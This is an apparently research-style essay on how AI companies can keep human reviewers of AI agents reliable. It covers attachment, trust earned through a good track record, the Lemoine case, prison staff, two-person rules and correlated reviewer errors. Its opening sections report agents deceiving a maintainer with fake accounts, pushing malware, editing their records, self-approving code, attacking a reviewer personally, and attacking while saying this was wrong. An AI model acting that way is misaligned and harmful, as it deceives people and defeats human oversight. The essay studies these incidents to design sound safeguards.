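The clearest known case of an AI agent trying to deceive a gatekeeper on its own initiative occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 used fake profiles to press an open-source maintainer to accept harmful code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

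Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by warning that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then tried to discredit him from a second account. To the maintainer, this would have looked like an ordinary disagreement between two strangers, although one was the agent whose code was in dispute. Evidence settled the matter, because a member of the public had opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment and seen what it did.

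AISI found no resulting harm, but said that for several of the agents' actions "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. One failed attempt is not enough to estimate how often such pressure would work. The target was also the maintainer of a public software project, not a trained reviewer, and had no particular reason to expect an AI agent behind the accounts. A reviewer at an AI company would have had more warning, and would usually know which accounts belonged to colleagues.

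The test conditions made misconduct more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agent had open internet access and that the institute had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that generally released models have. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions told the model the intended solution was off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

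Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly what it thought.

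After about four such edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. For some of these models, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with certain wordings of the question.

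Testers at AI companies should therefore be careful about what they conclude from an interview. A model can give an accurate and responsible answer about what it ought to do, and leave a tester with a good impression, without the tester learning how it behaves several hours into a difficult task. The impression is wrong even though the model did not lie in the usual sense, and training in how to spot manipulation would not have corrected it.

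A model's reasoning can also mislead the people who read its transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded from bad arguments that its targets were not real. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A reader who searches the reasoning for signs of bad intent would often find nothing, or a confident statement that nobody could get hurt.

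Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion after an earlier incident of its own. Its automated monitor would probably not have flagged that incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A human reader could make the same mistake. Reviewers can partly protect themselves by checking claims such as "this target is simulated" against the record, whether or not the model appears to believe them.

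Another company's model has behaved similarly. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated exercises before its release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its methods included creating fake identities. Because the targets were simulated, the exercises could not show whether a real person would have given in.

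An agent can also put pressure on someone who has already said no. Lynch and colleagues recount how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It could do this because it knew who had rejected its work. AI companies could easily hide reviewers' identities from agents by sending decisions under the review team's name and keeping individual names out of any records the agents can read.

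## Whether long contact with an AI system changes a reviewer's judgement

Most persuasion experiments consist of one conversation with a stranger, but an engineer who approves an agent's work may use the same model every day for months. The usual worry is that the engineer will grow fond of the model and judge it too leniently. This would require that long contact makes people attached to a model, that attachment makes them worse at judging it, and that both effects occur in reviewers whose job is to be suspicious. Researchers have fairly good evidence that contact builds some attachment, but much less that attachment distorts judgement. What is known about these reviewers comes mostly from individual cases.

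### Whether contact builds attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test, a randomised trial of 2,028 UK adults matched to the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, is far less capable than the best current models, but it is openly available, so the researchers could alter its internal workings.

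A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. Adding this direction while the model was writing made it warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They varied the amount to produce five versions, from -1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and randomly assigned each participant to one. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

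Every week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged six points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (+0.5) and was lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because people found that version overdone. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.28, so ordinary commercial models were already warm, and they were getting warmer.

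Separation distress rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all five versions of the model, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study, when people would lose access. Over the same month, people's sense of being understood by the model fell by 1.70 points a week, and they found the warm versions less engaging. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as individually showing this pattern of enjoying the conversations less while minding their loss more.

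At the end, participants could give up extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked with it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

The participants who discussed policy are the better comparison for most reviewers. They relied on the model 8.6 points less than those who discussed personal matters, and the gap widened over the month. Testers who explore how a model handles emotional conversations would be closer to the other group.

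Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes. This matters for the model whisperers proposed in *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, because one safeguard is that the model should not remember them. Forgetting would make it harder for a model to tailor its approach to a particular whisperer, but it probably wouldn't stop the whisperer from becoming attached.

A three-week American trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), found much the same about memory. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI system, or to none. Those with a system discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with the flattering or neutral system felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, even though it kept no record of earlier conversations.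 In the British trial this feeling declined. The two trials used different models and questions, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a reviewer.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longest ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing dependence could have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

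Among heavy users in that trial, conversations on assigned impersonal topics were associated with more dependence than open-ended conversations. Impersonal topics may therefore offer less protection than the British result suggests.

Both trials involved very little contact. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT study talked with ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over the month, and an engineer can easily spend longer than that with an agent in one day. Nobody has run a comparable trial on people who work with a model full time.

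People also differ a great deal in how they relate to chatbots. The psychologists Fabes, Martin and Costanzo point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) that some people treat a chatbot purely as a tool while others grieve when it changes. They cite a survey in which frequent users were more attached, though such a survey cannot show whether the frequent use or the attachment came first.

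### Whether attachment changes judgement

A reviewer's liking for a model matters to a company mainly if it leads the reviewer to miss errors, believe false explanations or hesitate to stop the model. No published experiment appears to have followed people as they grew attached to a model and then tested them for these effects, though existing studies each cover part of the question.

Two of the long trials are somewhat reassuring. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings of the model's helpfulness stayed level while separation distress rose, and that people rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. In the American trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the flattering system were more inclined to act on its advice. This inclination did not grow over three weeks, although the feeling of being understood did. So people can become more attached to a model without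 becoming more impressed by its advice. But both results are based on self-reports, and a reviewer who sincerely rates a model as average may still read its work less carefully.

Experiments on chatbot warmth have had mixed results, and they each lasted only a single session. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly and used emojis, even though they could look the answers up. But their accuracy on those questions did not fall detectably.

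The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment with 407 people, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). Participants read an expert recommendation about a flood-barrier budget for an imaginary city, and an AI assistant then argued against it. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive but had no detectable effect on people's final decisions. Most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking with the assistant, whatever its manner. A company that made its models less friendly would probably reduce attachment but could not count on better decisions.

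A model's warmth can also lead reviewers to make mistakes without changing their judgement. Kirk and colleagues tested a slightly wider range of warmth settings than they used in their trial, and a measure of the model's sycophancy (its tendency to tell users what they want to hear) rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. A reviewer who asks such a model whether a change is safe may get a worse answer and so make more errors. Staffing rules would not fix this problem, so developers would have to fix it in the model.

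The studies closest to stopping a system involve robots. *It was Tragic* (2025) summarises a 2007 experiment in which people hesitated more to switch off a robot that was pleasant and intelligent than one that was less so. In a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, people who felt more positive about robots were more likely to comply when one asked not to be turned off. These participants had not spent months with the robot, and leaving it running would have done no harm. The results suggest that liking a machine can make people slower to switch it off, but not that a safety reviewer would leave a dangerous one on.

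### Trust from a good track record

A reviewer can trust a model too much without feeling affection for it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of repeated contact from the effect of learning that a model is usually right. Students first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of those questions with a model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

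In the third experiment, the model gave either four right answers in a row or four wrong ones. After each of these conversations, some students found out the correct answer and others did not. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the model argue for the wrong answer.

| What happened in the first four conversations | Students persuaded of the wrong answer: told the correct answers | Students persuaded of the wrong answer: not told |
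|---|---|---|
| The model was always right | 67 percent | 38 percent |
| The model was always wrong | 21 percent | 48 percent |

The model's track record had no detectable effect on how much students trusted it if they never learned the correct answers. In an earlier experiment without feedback, trust started high and stayed about the same from one conversation to the next. Contact alone therefore did not build trust, at least over five short conversations.

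Feedback protected students from the model that had always been wrong, but it made the reliable model more dangerous the one time that model argued for a falsehood. This may be a bigger problem for approvers than attachment is. An engineer whose agent has been right for six months has good evidence that it is reliable, and is therefore less likely to notice when it is wrong.

An AI company should still tell reviewers how their past decisions turned out, because without feedback they cannot learn which models to distrust. It could also plant some false explanations among the seeded test cases, so that reviewers never see a perfect record. The participants were undergraduates with little at stake, so a company would have to check whether this works on its own staff.

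Students also had trouble working out why a model was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose advisor had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them, although the researchers had in fact told it to do so. A reviewer who notices that a model's reports are unreliable might likewise file a bug report when they should raise an alarm.

There is little evidence on professionals. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time while recognising that it made mistakes. Their trust depended partly on how consistent and transparent the system was. The increase in trust may have been reasonable, since a system with known flaws can still deserve more trust than a new user gives it.

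An AI company could test the effect of familiarity by giving its reviewers seeded cases from a model they have worked with for months and equally difficult ones from a model they hardly know, with the models' names removed, and comparing how many they catch from each. If the true catch rates were 70 and 80 percent, the company would need about 290 cases of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Ten reviewers who each read five seeded cases a week would finish all 580 in about 12 weeks.

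### The case of Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, is the best-known example of a tester whose view of a model changed. In autumn 2021 he began talking with LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to test whether it used discriminatory or hate speech. The Washington Post's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022) reports that when they discussed religion, the chatbot's answers turned to its own rights and personhood, and he began asking it about them. The chatbot also changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. According to a CNN report carried by ABC7, he exchanged thousands of messages with the system.

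In March 2022, Lemoine and a collaborator at Google interviewed LaMDA about whether it was sentient. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) explains that they joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own questions, but none of LaMDA's answers. The introduction says that LaMDA's argument "at least deserves to be examined", without asking readers to accept the conclusion outright.

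Lemoine took the evidence to his superiors. A Google vice president and the company's head of responsible innovation looked into his claims and dismissed them. He later said one vice president had laughed at him, according to Michigan Public (2022). Lemoine then hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoke to a member of the US House of Representatives. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that Google put him on leave in early June for violating confidentiality. He went public soon afterwards.

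Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed the chatbot appeared to be alive. On 22 July it dismissed Lemoine. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had tried for many months to clarify this with him (PhilSTAR Life, *Google fires engineer who claimed AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). It said it dismissed him because he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies" (Dawn, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). Lemoine had not changed his mind, and said that for six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what it believed its rights were (Cabral, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*, 2022).

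Lemoine's belief that LaMDA mattered morally does not prove that the system manipulated him. A person can reach that view by reasoning, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Nothing in the public record suggests that LaMDA was trying to recruit him, and Google's rejection of his claims doesn't settle the philosophical question.

Long contact with an AI system can change people's beliefs about whether such systems are conscious. In the British trial, people who used warm versions of the model for a month were about five points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious than people who used cold versions. Both groups talked with the same underlying model, so its manner must have caused the difference. The result helps explain how people come to believe this, but it isn't evidence about whether the belief is true.

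A company has better reason to look at what Lemoine did. He started as LaMDA's tester and ended up finding it a lawyer, a change of role any employer would want to know about. The public accounts do not show whether he became worse at detecting hate speech or held back any results. He raised his concern internally first, and the harm Google alleged was the disclosure of confidential information. Google could reasonably have let someone with his views keep testing the model, as long as a person acting as its advocate did not also decide alone whether it was safe.

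The Lemoine case is weak evidence of how often long contact with an AI system changes a reviewer's judgement. One public dispute among hundreds of staff suggests that open advocacy was rare, but someone who quietly became more lenient would not have made the news. LaMDA was also much less capable than current models, and Google had asked Lemoine to look for offensive language rather than to resist being influenced.

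### What prison staff show

Prison services have longer experience of staff spending months with people who may want to influence them, and they commonly warn new employees about manipulation. The sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey for *The Society of Captives* (1958), described three ways guards lost their authority over prisoners. Some became friendly with the men they saw all day and found it hard to report them. Others overlooked small offences in return for good behaviour, because their superiors judged them by how smoothly the cell block ran. Some let trusted prisoners take over minor duties, which were then hard to take back.

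A company that watched only for reviewers growing fond of an AI system would miss two other ways their judgement can be compromised, neither of which requires affection. An engineer with a deadline depends on an agent much as a prison guard depends on prisoners to keep a cell block quiet, and may overlook a small breach to keep the work moving. An engineer who lets the agent write its own risk summaries has given it part of the job of checking itself.

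For the later study *Prison Guard Predators* (2003), Worley, Marquart and Mullings interviewed Texas prisoners who had formed improper relationships with staff. Some wanted romance, some wanted smuggled goods or other favours, and some mainly wanted to cause trouble. Because the researchers chose prisoners who had succeeded, the interviews cannot show how many employees refused.

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, cut their way out of the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York. The state's Inspector General published a report on the escape the following year. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, had grown close to both men. She smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools, and agreed to drive the getaway car but did not turn up. Gene Palmer, an officer who had known Matt for years, had accepted paintings from him and done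 him favours in return. Mitchell hid tools in frozen meat, which Palmer carried in. He said he did not know the tools were there.

The Inspector General also found that staff had long neglected basic checks. Officers did not search employees' bags properly at the front gate, inspect cells thoroughly or carry out night counts as the rules required. A proper bag search could have caught the tools, whatever Mitchell felt about the prisoners. This finding supports AI companies using checks that work whether or not a reviewer has become attached to the system, such as automatic logs that the reviewer cannot edit.

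The comparison with prisons is imperfect. Prisoners can offer physical affection and gifts, or threaten people in person, and they plainly want to get out. A model can influence its reviewer only through words, and may have no goal that requires anything from its reviewer. Conversations with a model also usually leave a complete record that a manager can read later, whereas nobody transcribes what a prisoner says to an officer on the landing.

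Reviewers are in a harder position than prison officers in two other ways. A prisoner can try to manipulate only a few officers at a time, but copies of one model may talk with every reviewer in the company. Prison managers also want staff to keep their distance from prisoners, while an AI company wants its employees to use the model heavily and its customers to like it. The prison cases show that people can be influenced by those they watch even when they are trained and their job requires suspicion, but a company can't use these cases to estimate how often its own reviewers would be influenced.

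### Limits on contact time

Several people have proposed limiting how long staff spend with a model. One proposal posted online would cap each session with a very advanced AI system at 30 minutes and each person's total at two hours a day. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* would require an hour's break after each hour with the model, which allows about four hours in an eight-hour day. It also suggests fewer than 15 messages an hour.

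GPAI Policy Lab requires its staff to stop after more than 90 minutes with an AI system on the same high-stakes topic without talking to another person. Mechanical work such as debugging and formatting is exempt, and the organisation sets no limit on total daily time with AI systems. It has asked critics whether the 90-minute threshold is wrong.

None of these numbers is based on a measured threshold. The participants in the British trial talked with a model for no more than about ten minutes a day, and their separation distress still rose. The strictest proposal would allow at least twelve times as much daily contact. No one has shown that judgement gets worse after 30, 60 or 90 minutes with a model. The nearest measured figure is the half-hour that Bainbridge cited as the limit for attention to a quiet display.

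Short sessions and enforced breaks may help tired reviewers, but they would do less about trust that is already high in the first conversation, as it was among the students, or that has built up over months of good work by a model. GPAI Policy Lab's rule also makes people talk to a colleague who has not spent the last hour and a half on the same argument. That colleague might notice a weak premise even if the time limit is arbitrary.

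Strict limits on how long testers spend with a model would interfere with some testing. Mythos 5 gave responsible answers when researchers questioned it directly but attacked when they let it continue its task, so testers need to see how models behave deep into long tasks. A company could keep the model's session running and have testers take turns, each reading the transcript before taking over. Each new tester would lose some time catching up but would see the conversation as an outsider does.

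Until someone measures a threshold, a company could set a provisional limit on session length based on tiredness, and record how long each reviewer had been working with the model before each seeded case. If reviewers' catch rates fell after the first hour, the company would have reason to shorten the limit. If the rates depended more on how many months a reviewer had worked with the same model, shorter sessions would not be enough.

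## Whether a second person and divided duties add protection

If a company cannot be sure of any one reviewer's judgement, it can use two-person rules and separation of duties so that no one person's judgement decides the outcome. Either arrangement limits the damage if a model persuades, misleads or wears down a reviewer. How much protection it gives depends mainly on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

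### The nuclear two-person rule

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task.

A US Air Force instruction (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to hold a reliability certification, know the safety requirements of the task, have a designated role in it and have passed a closed-book test with a score of at least 80 percent. If one of them starts to do something wrong, the other must step in at once and then report it. Air Force staff must also report a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. An AI company that adopted this standard would log an incident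 each time one person restarted a paused agent alone, even when restarting it was the right decision. The company could then fix the gap in its procedures before anyone exploited it.

Equipment can enforce the rule too. In American missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. For some maintenance work, the US Air Force secures an entrance with two combination locks and lets nobody learn both combinations. AI companies can do the same with software that rejects certain commands until two people have entered separate credentials. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to model weights. But the software has to confirm that the approvals come from two different people. In July 2026, the agent running on Mythos 5 used a second account to approve its own code, which would have satisfied any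 rule that only counted approvals.

The nuclear two-person rule suits actions such as changing an agent's permissions or releasing a model better than it suits judging outputs. Nuclear crews follow written procedures, so a colleague can see someone reach for the wrong switch. A reviewer who misjudges a transcript does nothing visibly wrong, so a second person can catch the mistake only by judging the transcript again. That second reviewer is more like a nurse who checks a colleague's work.

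### Dividing duties

Banks usually have one person enter a payment, another approve it and a third reconcile the accounts, so anyone who wants to steal money and hide the theft needs help. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that settled its trades, so he could hide the losses in an account he controlled. Routinely giving those two jobs to different people could have exposed him even if nobody had suspected him.

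The US Air Force divides duties around nuclear weapons in a similar way. One group of people stores and counts tamper-evident seals, and another installs them. When a maintenance team seals a certain door, it checks the seal's serial number with someone at another site. An organisation that carries out an independent safety analysis must not be directly responsible for designing, producing, maintaining or operating the item it analyses, and it must say so if it cannot guarantee its independence.

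In an AI company, the person who talks with a model should not be able to change its permissions, a restriction the model-whisperer proposal also includes. A tester who came to believe that a model deserved more access would then have to ask a colleague for it and explain why. The team that wants to ship a model should also not clear the flags raised against it, because even honest team members may read an ambiguous transcript generously when a launch is close.

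Someone outside both teams should keep the original transcripts in storage that agents cannot write to. That person could also store a digital fingerprint of each transcript when the system creates it, so that a reviewer could tell whether the text had changed. This would have helped at OpenAI, where METR found that agents had altered some of their own records. The Air Force uses a similar safeguard when it checks a seal number off-site.

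When the task is to judge an output, two reviewers would each read the record and write a verdict before seeing the other's. The EU's AI Act will require something similar for biometric matches. Both reviewers would have to approve the action, so either could stop it, as in the nuclear rule. This makes false alarms more common. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5 percent of good outputs, and they err independently, together they will stop nearly 10 percent. A third person could settle disagreements while the action is on hold.

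### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly clears a bad output with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both clear it with probability p². Usually, though, an output that fools one person is more likely than average to fool another. The correlation r measures this overlap. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The probability that both wrongly clear the output is then

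p² + r·p(1−p)

The second term is the extra risk from shared mistakes. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, p(1−p) is the variance of one reviewer's results, and multiplying it by r gives the covariance between the two reviewers' results.

| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | Both clear a bad output, if each clears 10 percent alone | Both clear a bad output, if each clears 20 percent alone |
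|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 0.3 | 3.7 percent | 8.8 percent |
| 0.6 | 6.4 percent | 13.6 percent |
| 1 | 10.0 percent | 20.0 percent |

If two careful reviewers each clear 10 percent of bad outputs, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the share that both clear from 1 percent to 3.7 percent. That is still much better than one person working alone. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their individual rates rise to 20 percent, the pair will clear 8.8 percent. The company would then be paying two people to do little better than one careful reviewer. If the individual rates rose above about 22 percent, the pair would do worse than that one reviewer.

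When both reviewers read output from the same model, r is likely to rise. Tiredness and slips of attention affect people separately, so a second person catches many of the mistakes they cause, but a misleading explanation can fool both reviewers. Suppose one bad output in ten comes with an explanation persuasive enough that each reviewer clears it 55 percent of the time, and each clears 5 percent of the other bad outputs. Each reviewer then clears 10 percent of bad outputs overall, and both clear the same one 3.25 percent of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, even if the reviewers have never met. Nearly all of these shared failures come from the outputs with persuasive explanations.

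The correlation would rise further if the model could read the first reviewer's objections and improve its explanation before the second reviewer saw it. Human adversaries also try to reach both people at once, as the Northern Bank thieves did with the two managers.

Telling reviewers not to confer wouldn't solve this problem, because they would still read the same text. DeBardeleben argues that a useful second check needs a different task or independent information, and that separate reviewers can fail together if they rely on the same misleading context or the same tool. A company could give one reviewer the agent's explanation and the other only the log of its actions. In the example above, the reviewer with only the log might clear 15 percent of bad outputs for lack of context. If that rate did not depend on how persuasive the explanation was, the pair would clear 1.5 percent. A weaker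 reviewer with separate information can therefore add more protection than a stronger one who reads the same explanation.

Nobody has published a value of r, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, for people who review AI systems. A company could estimate its own by giving the same seeded test cases to two reviewers separately. If each missed 10 percent of 200 cases, they would both miss about two if their mistakes were independent, and about seven if r were 0.3. The seeded cases would need to include misleading explanations written by a model, because these are the main reason to expect a high correlation.

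### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues (2020) searched for studies of this practice published up to October 2018 and found 13 that met their criteria, three of which were of good quality. They concluded that there was little compelling evidence that double-checking significantly reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argued that hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously.

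One of the good studies was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among nurses who double-checked, 33 percent caught the wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of those who checked alone. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100 percent and 54 percent. The comparison is flawed because the double-checkers were giving insulin and the others a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin. The sample was also too small to rule out chance as the cause of the wrong-dose difference.

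Even so, two thirds of the double-checkers missed the dose error. Nurses can spot a wrong drug by comparing two names, but to catch a wrong dose they may have to redo a calculation, and they often skip it. Koyama and colleagues report that in 2,000 observed drug administrations at a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. A second person reviewing an AI agent's work could easily fall into the same habit and confirm that the agent had worked on the right files without working out whether its change was safe.

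In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the double checks their hospital required, but rarely did them independently. Usually one nurse primed the other, for example by saying what the dose should be. Errors were no less frequent or serious with these primed checks than with single checks. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

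When nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, however, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Perhaps these nurses asked for help when they had doubts, and their colleagues took the request seriously. Or perhaps nurses who ask for extra checks are more careful in general. An observational study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but AI companies could easily act on the first, more hopeful one by letting any reviewer ask for a second opinion without having to justify it.

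Pressure makes second checks less reliable. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors when they double-checked the medicine, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it. An approver who is holding up an urgent task may do no better.

The largest trial in the review by Koyama and colleagues, a 1992 study, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. The recorded error rate was 2.12 per thousand doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. If those checks had taken as long as the ones Westbrook and colleagues timed, the wards would have spent about 124 hours on double-checking for each recorded error prevented. The true figure was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary reports and must have missed many errors. An AI company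 might be willing to spend 124 hours to prevent one bad release, but not to prevent one faulty line in an internal script.

Koyama and colleagues describe two other ways a second check can fail. Junior nurses may let a senior colleague's mistake stand, and each checker may assume that the other is taking responsibility. AI companies can reduce both problems by hiding each reviewer's name from the other until both have given their verdicts, and by recording who gave which verdict so that each reviewer remains answerable for their own.

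### When both people gain from saying yes

Hospital nurses want the medicine to be right, but two reviewers at an AI company may also both want a launch to go ahead, in which case a second signature may add very little. Economists have tested this with the four-eyes principle, the financial term for requiring two people to approve a decision.

Experiments on adding a second person have had mixed results. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added the four-eyes principle to a standard corruption game and found that it increased corrupt behaviour. Team members' messages to each other showed that arguments about profit prevailed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the side offering the bribe. This made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A student paper by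 Horten, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, cites another experiment that also found more corruption with two people than with one.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's result applies more directly to the people who request approval than to those who grant it. It gives some reason to have two engineers sign any request to exempt an agent from a rule, at least if the same engineers will make such requests for months.

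Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *Corrupt Collaboration*, found that people cheated more with a partner than alone. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number. A second player saw the report, rolled privately and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest pairs would have matched in about 17 percent of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the main experiment reported matches in 81.5 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for people who made both rolls themselves.

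Reported matches fell to about 41 percent when the second player received a fixed €1 whatever happened. Fixing only the first player's pay had almost the same effect, even though the first player couldn't create a match alone. Dishonesty also seemed to spread within pairs. Five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did so. A repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results.

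These players were students who lied for a few euros, and a false report would have hurt nobody, whereas most reviewers who approve a bad output have made an honest mistake. Still, the experiment suggests that a company should not draw both reviewers from a team whose bonuses depend on the launch, and that including even one person with nothing to gain could help a good deal. It also gives another reason to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, who may take a colleague's casual approval as permission to be casual too.

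The studies most strongly support using a second person who gains nothing from agreeing and has something definite to compare, such as the name on a label. The case for independent verdicts relies more on the arithmetic, because the nurses in the study by Westbrook and colleagues checked independently too rarely to show how well it works.

### When redundancy backfires

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Each new guard could become an insider threat. Guards may also shirk because they expect someone else to notice a threat, and managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks. Sagan supported this with theory and historical cases, which do not show how often extra guards do more harm than good.

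Whether an extra reviewer adds risk depends on what each reviewer can do alone. If an approval needs two particular reviewers, a model gains little by winning over one of them. If any two of ten reviewers will do, an engineer in a hurry can learn which two are the most lenient and always ask them. Software could prevent this by assigning reviewers at random. Adding reviewers who can each approve alone is worse, because each one is another person the model could win over.

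Shirking raises p in the formula and can turn a good pair into a poor one. Managers' overconfidence causes harm that the formula doesn't capture. A company whose pairs let through 3.7 percent of bad outputs, down from 10 percent with single reviewers, might feel safe enough to give its agents riskier work. If the agents then produced three times as many bad outputs, slightly more would get through than before the company introduced pairs.

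Even in a well-designed pair, the second reader uses scarce time that could go to other transcripts, and adds less protection when both readers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reader misses 20 percent of misconduct, two readers together catch 96 percent when their misses are independent, but about 91 percent when their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Hospitals have the same shortage of staff time, and *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists the lack of a second nurse, interruptions and heavy workloads among the main reasons required checks do not happen.

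### What compartments cost

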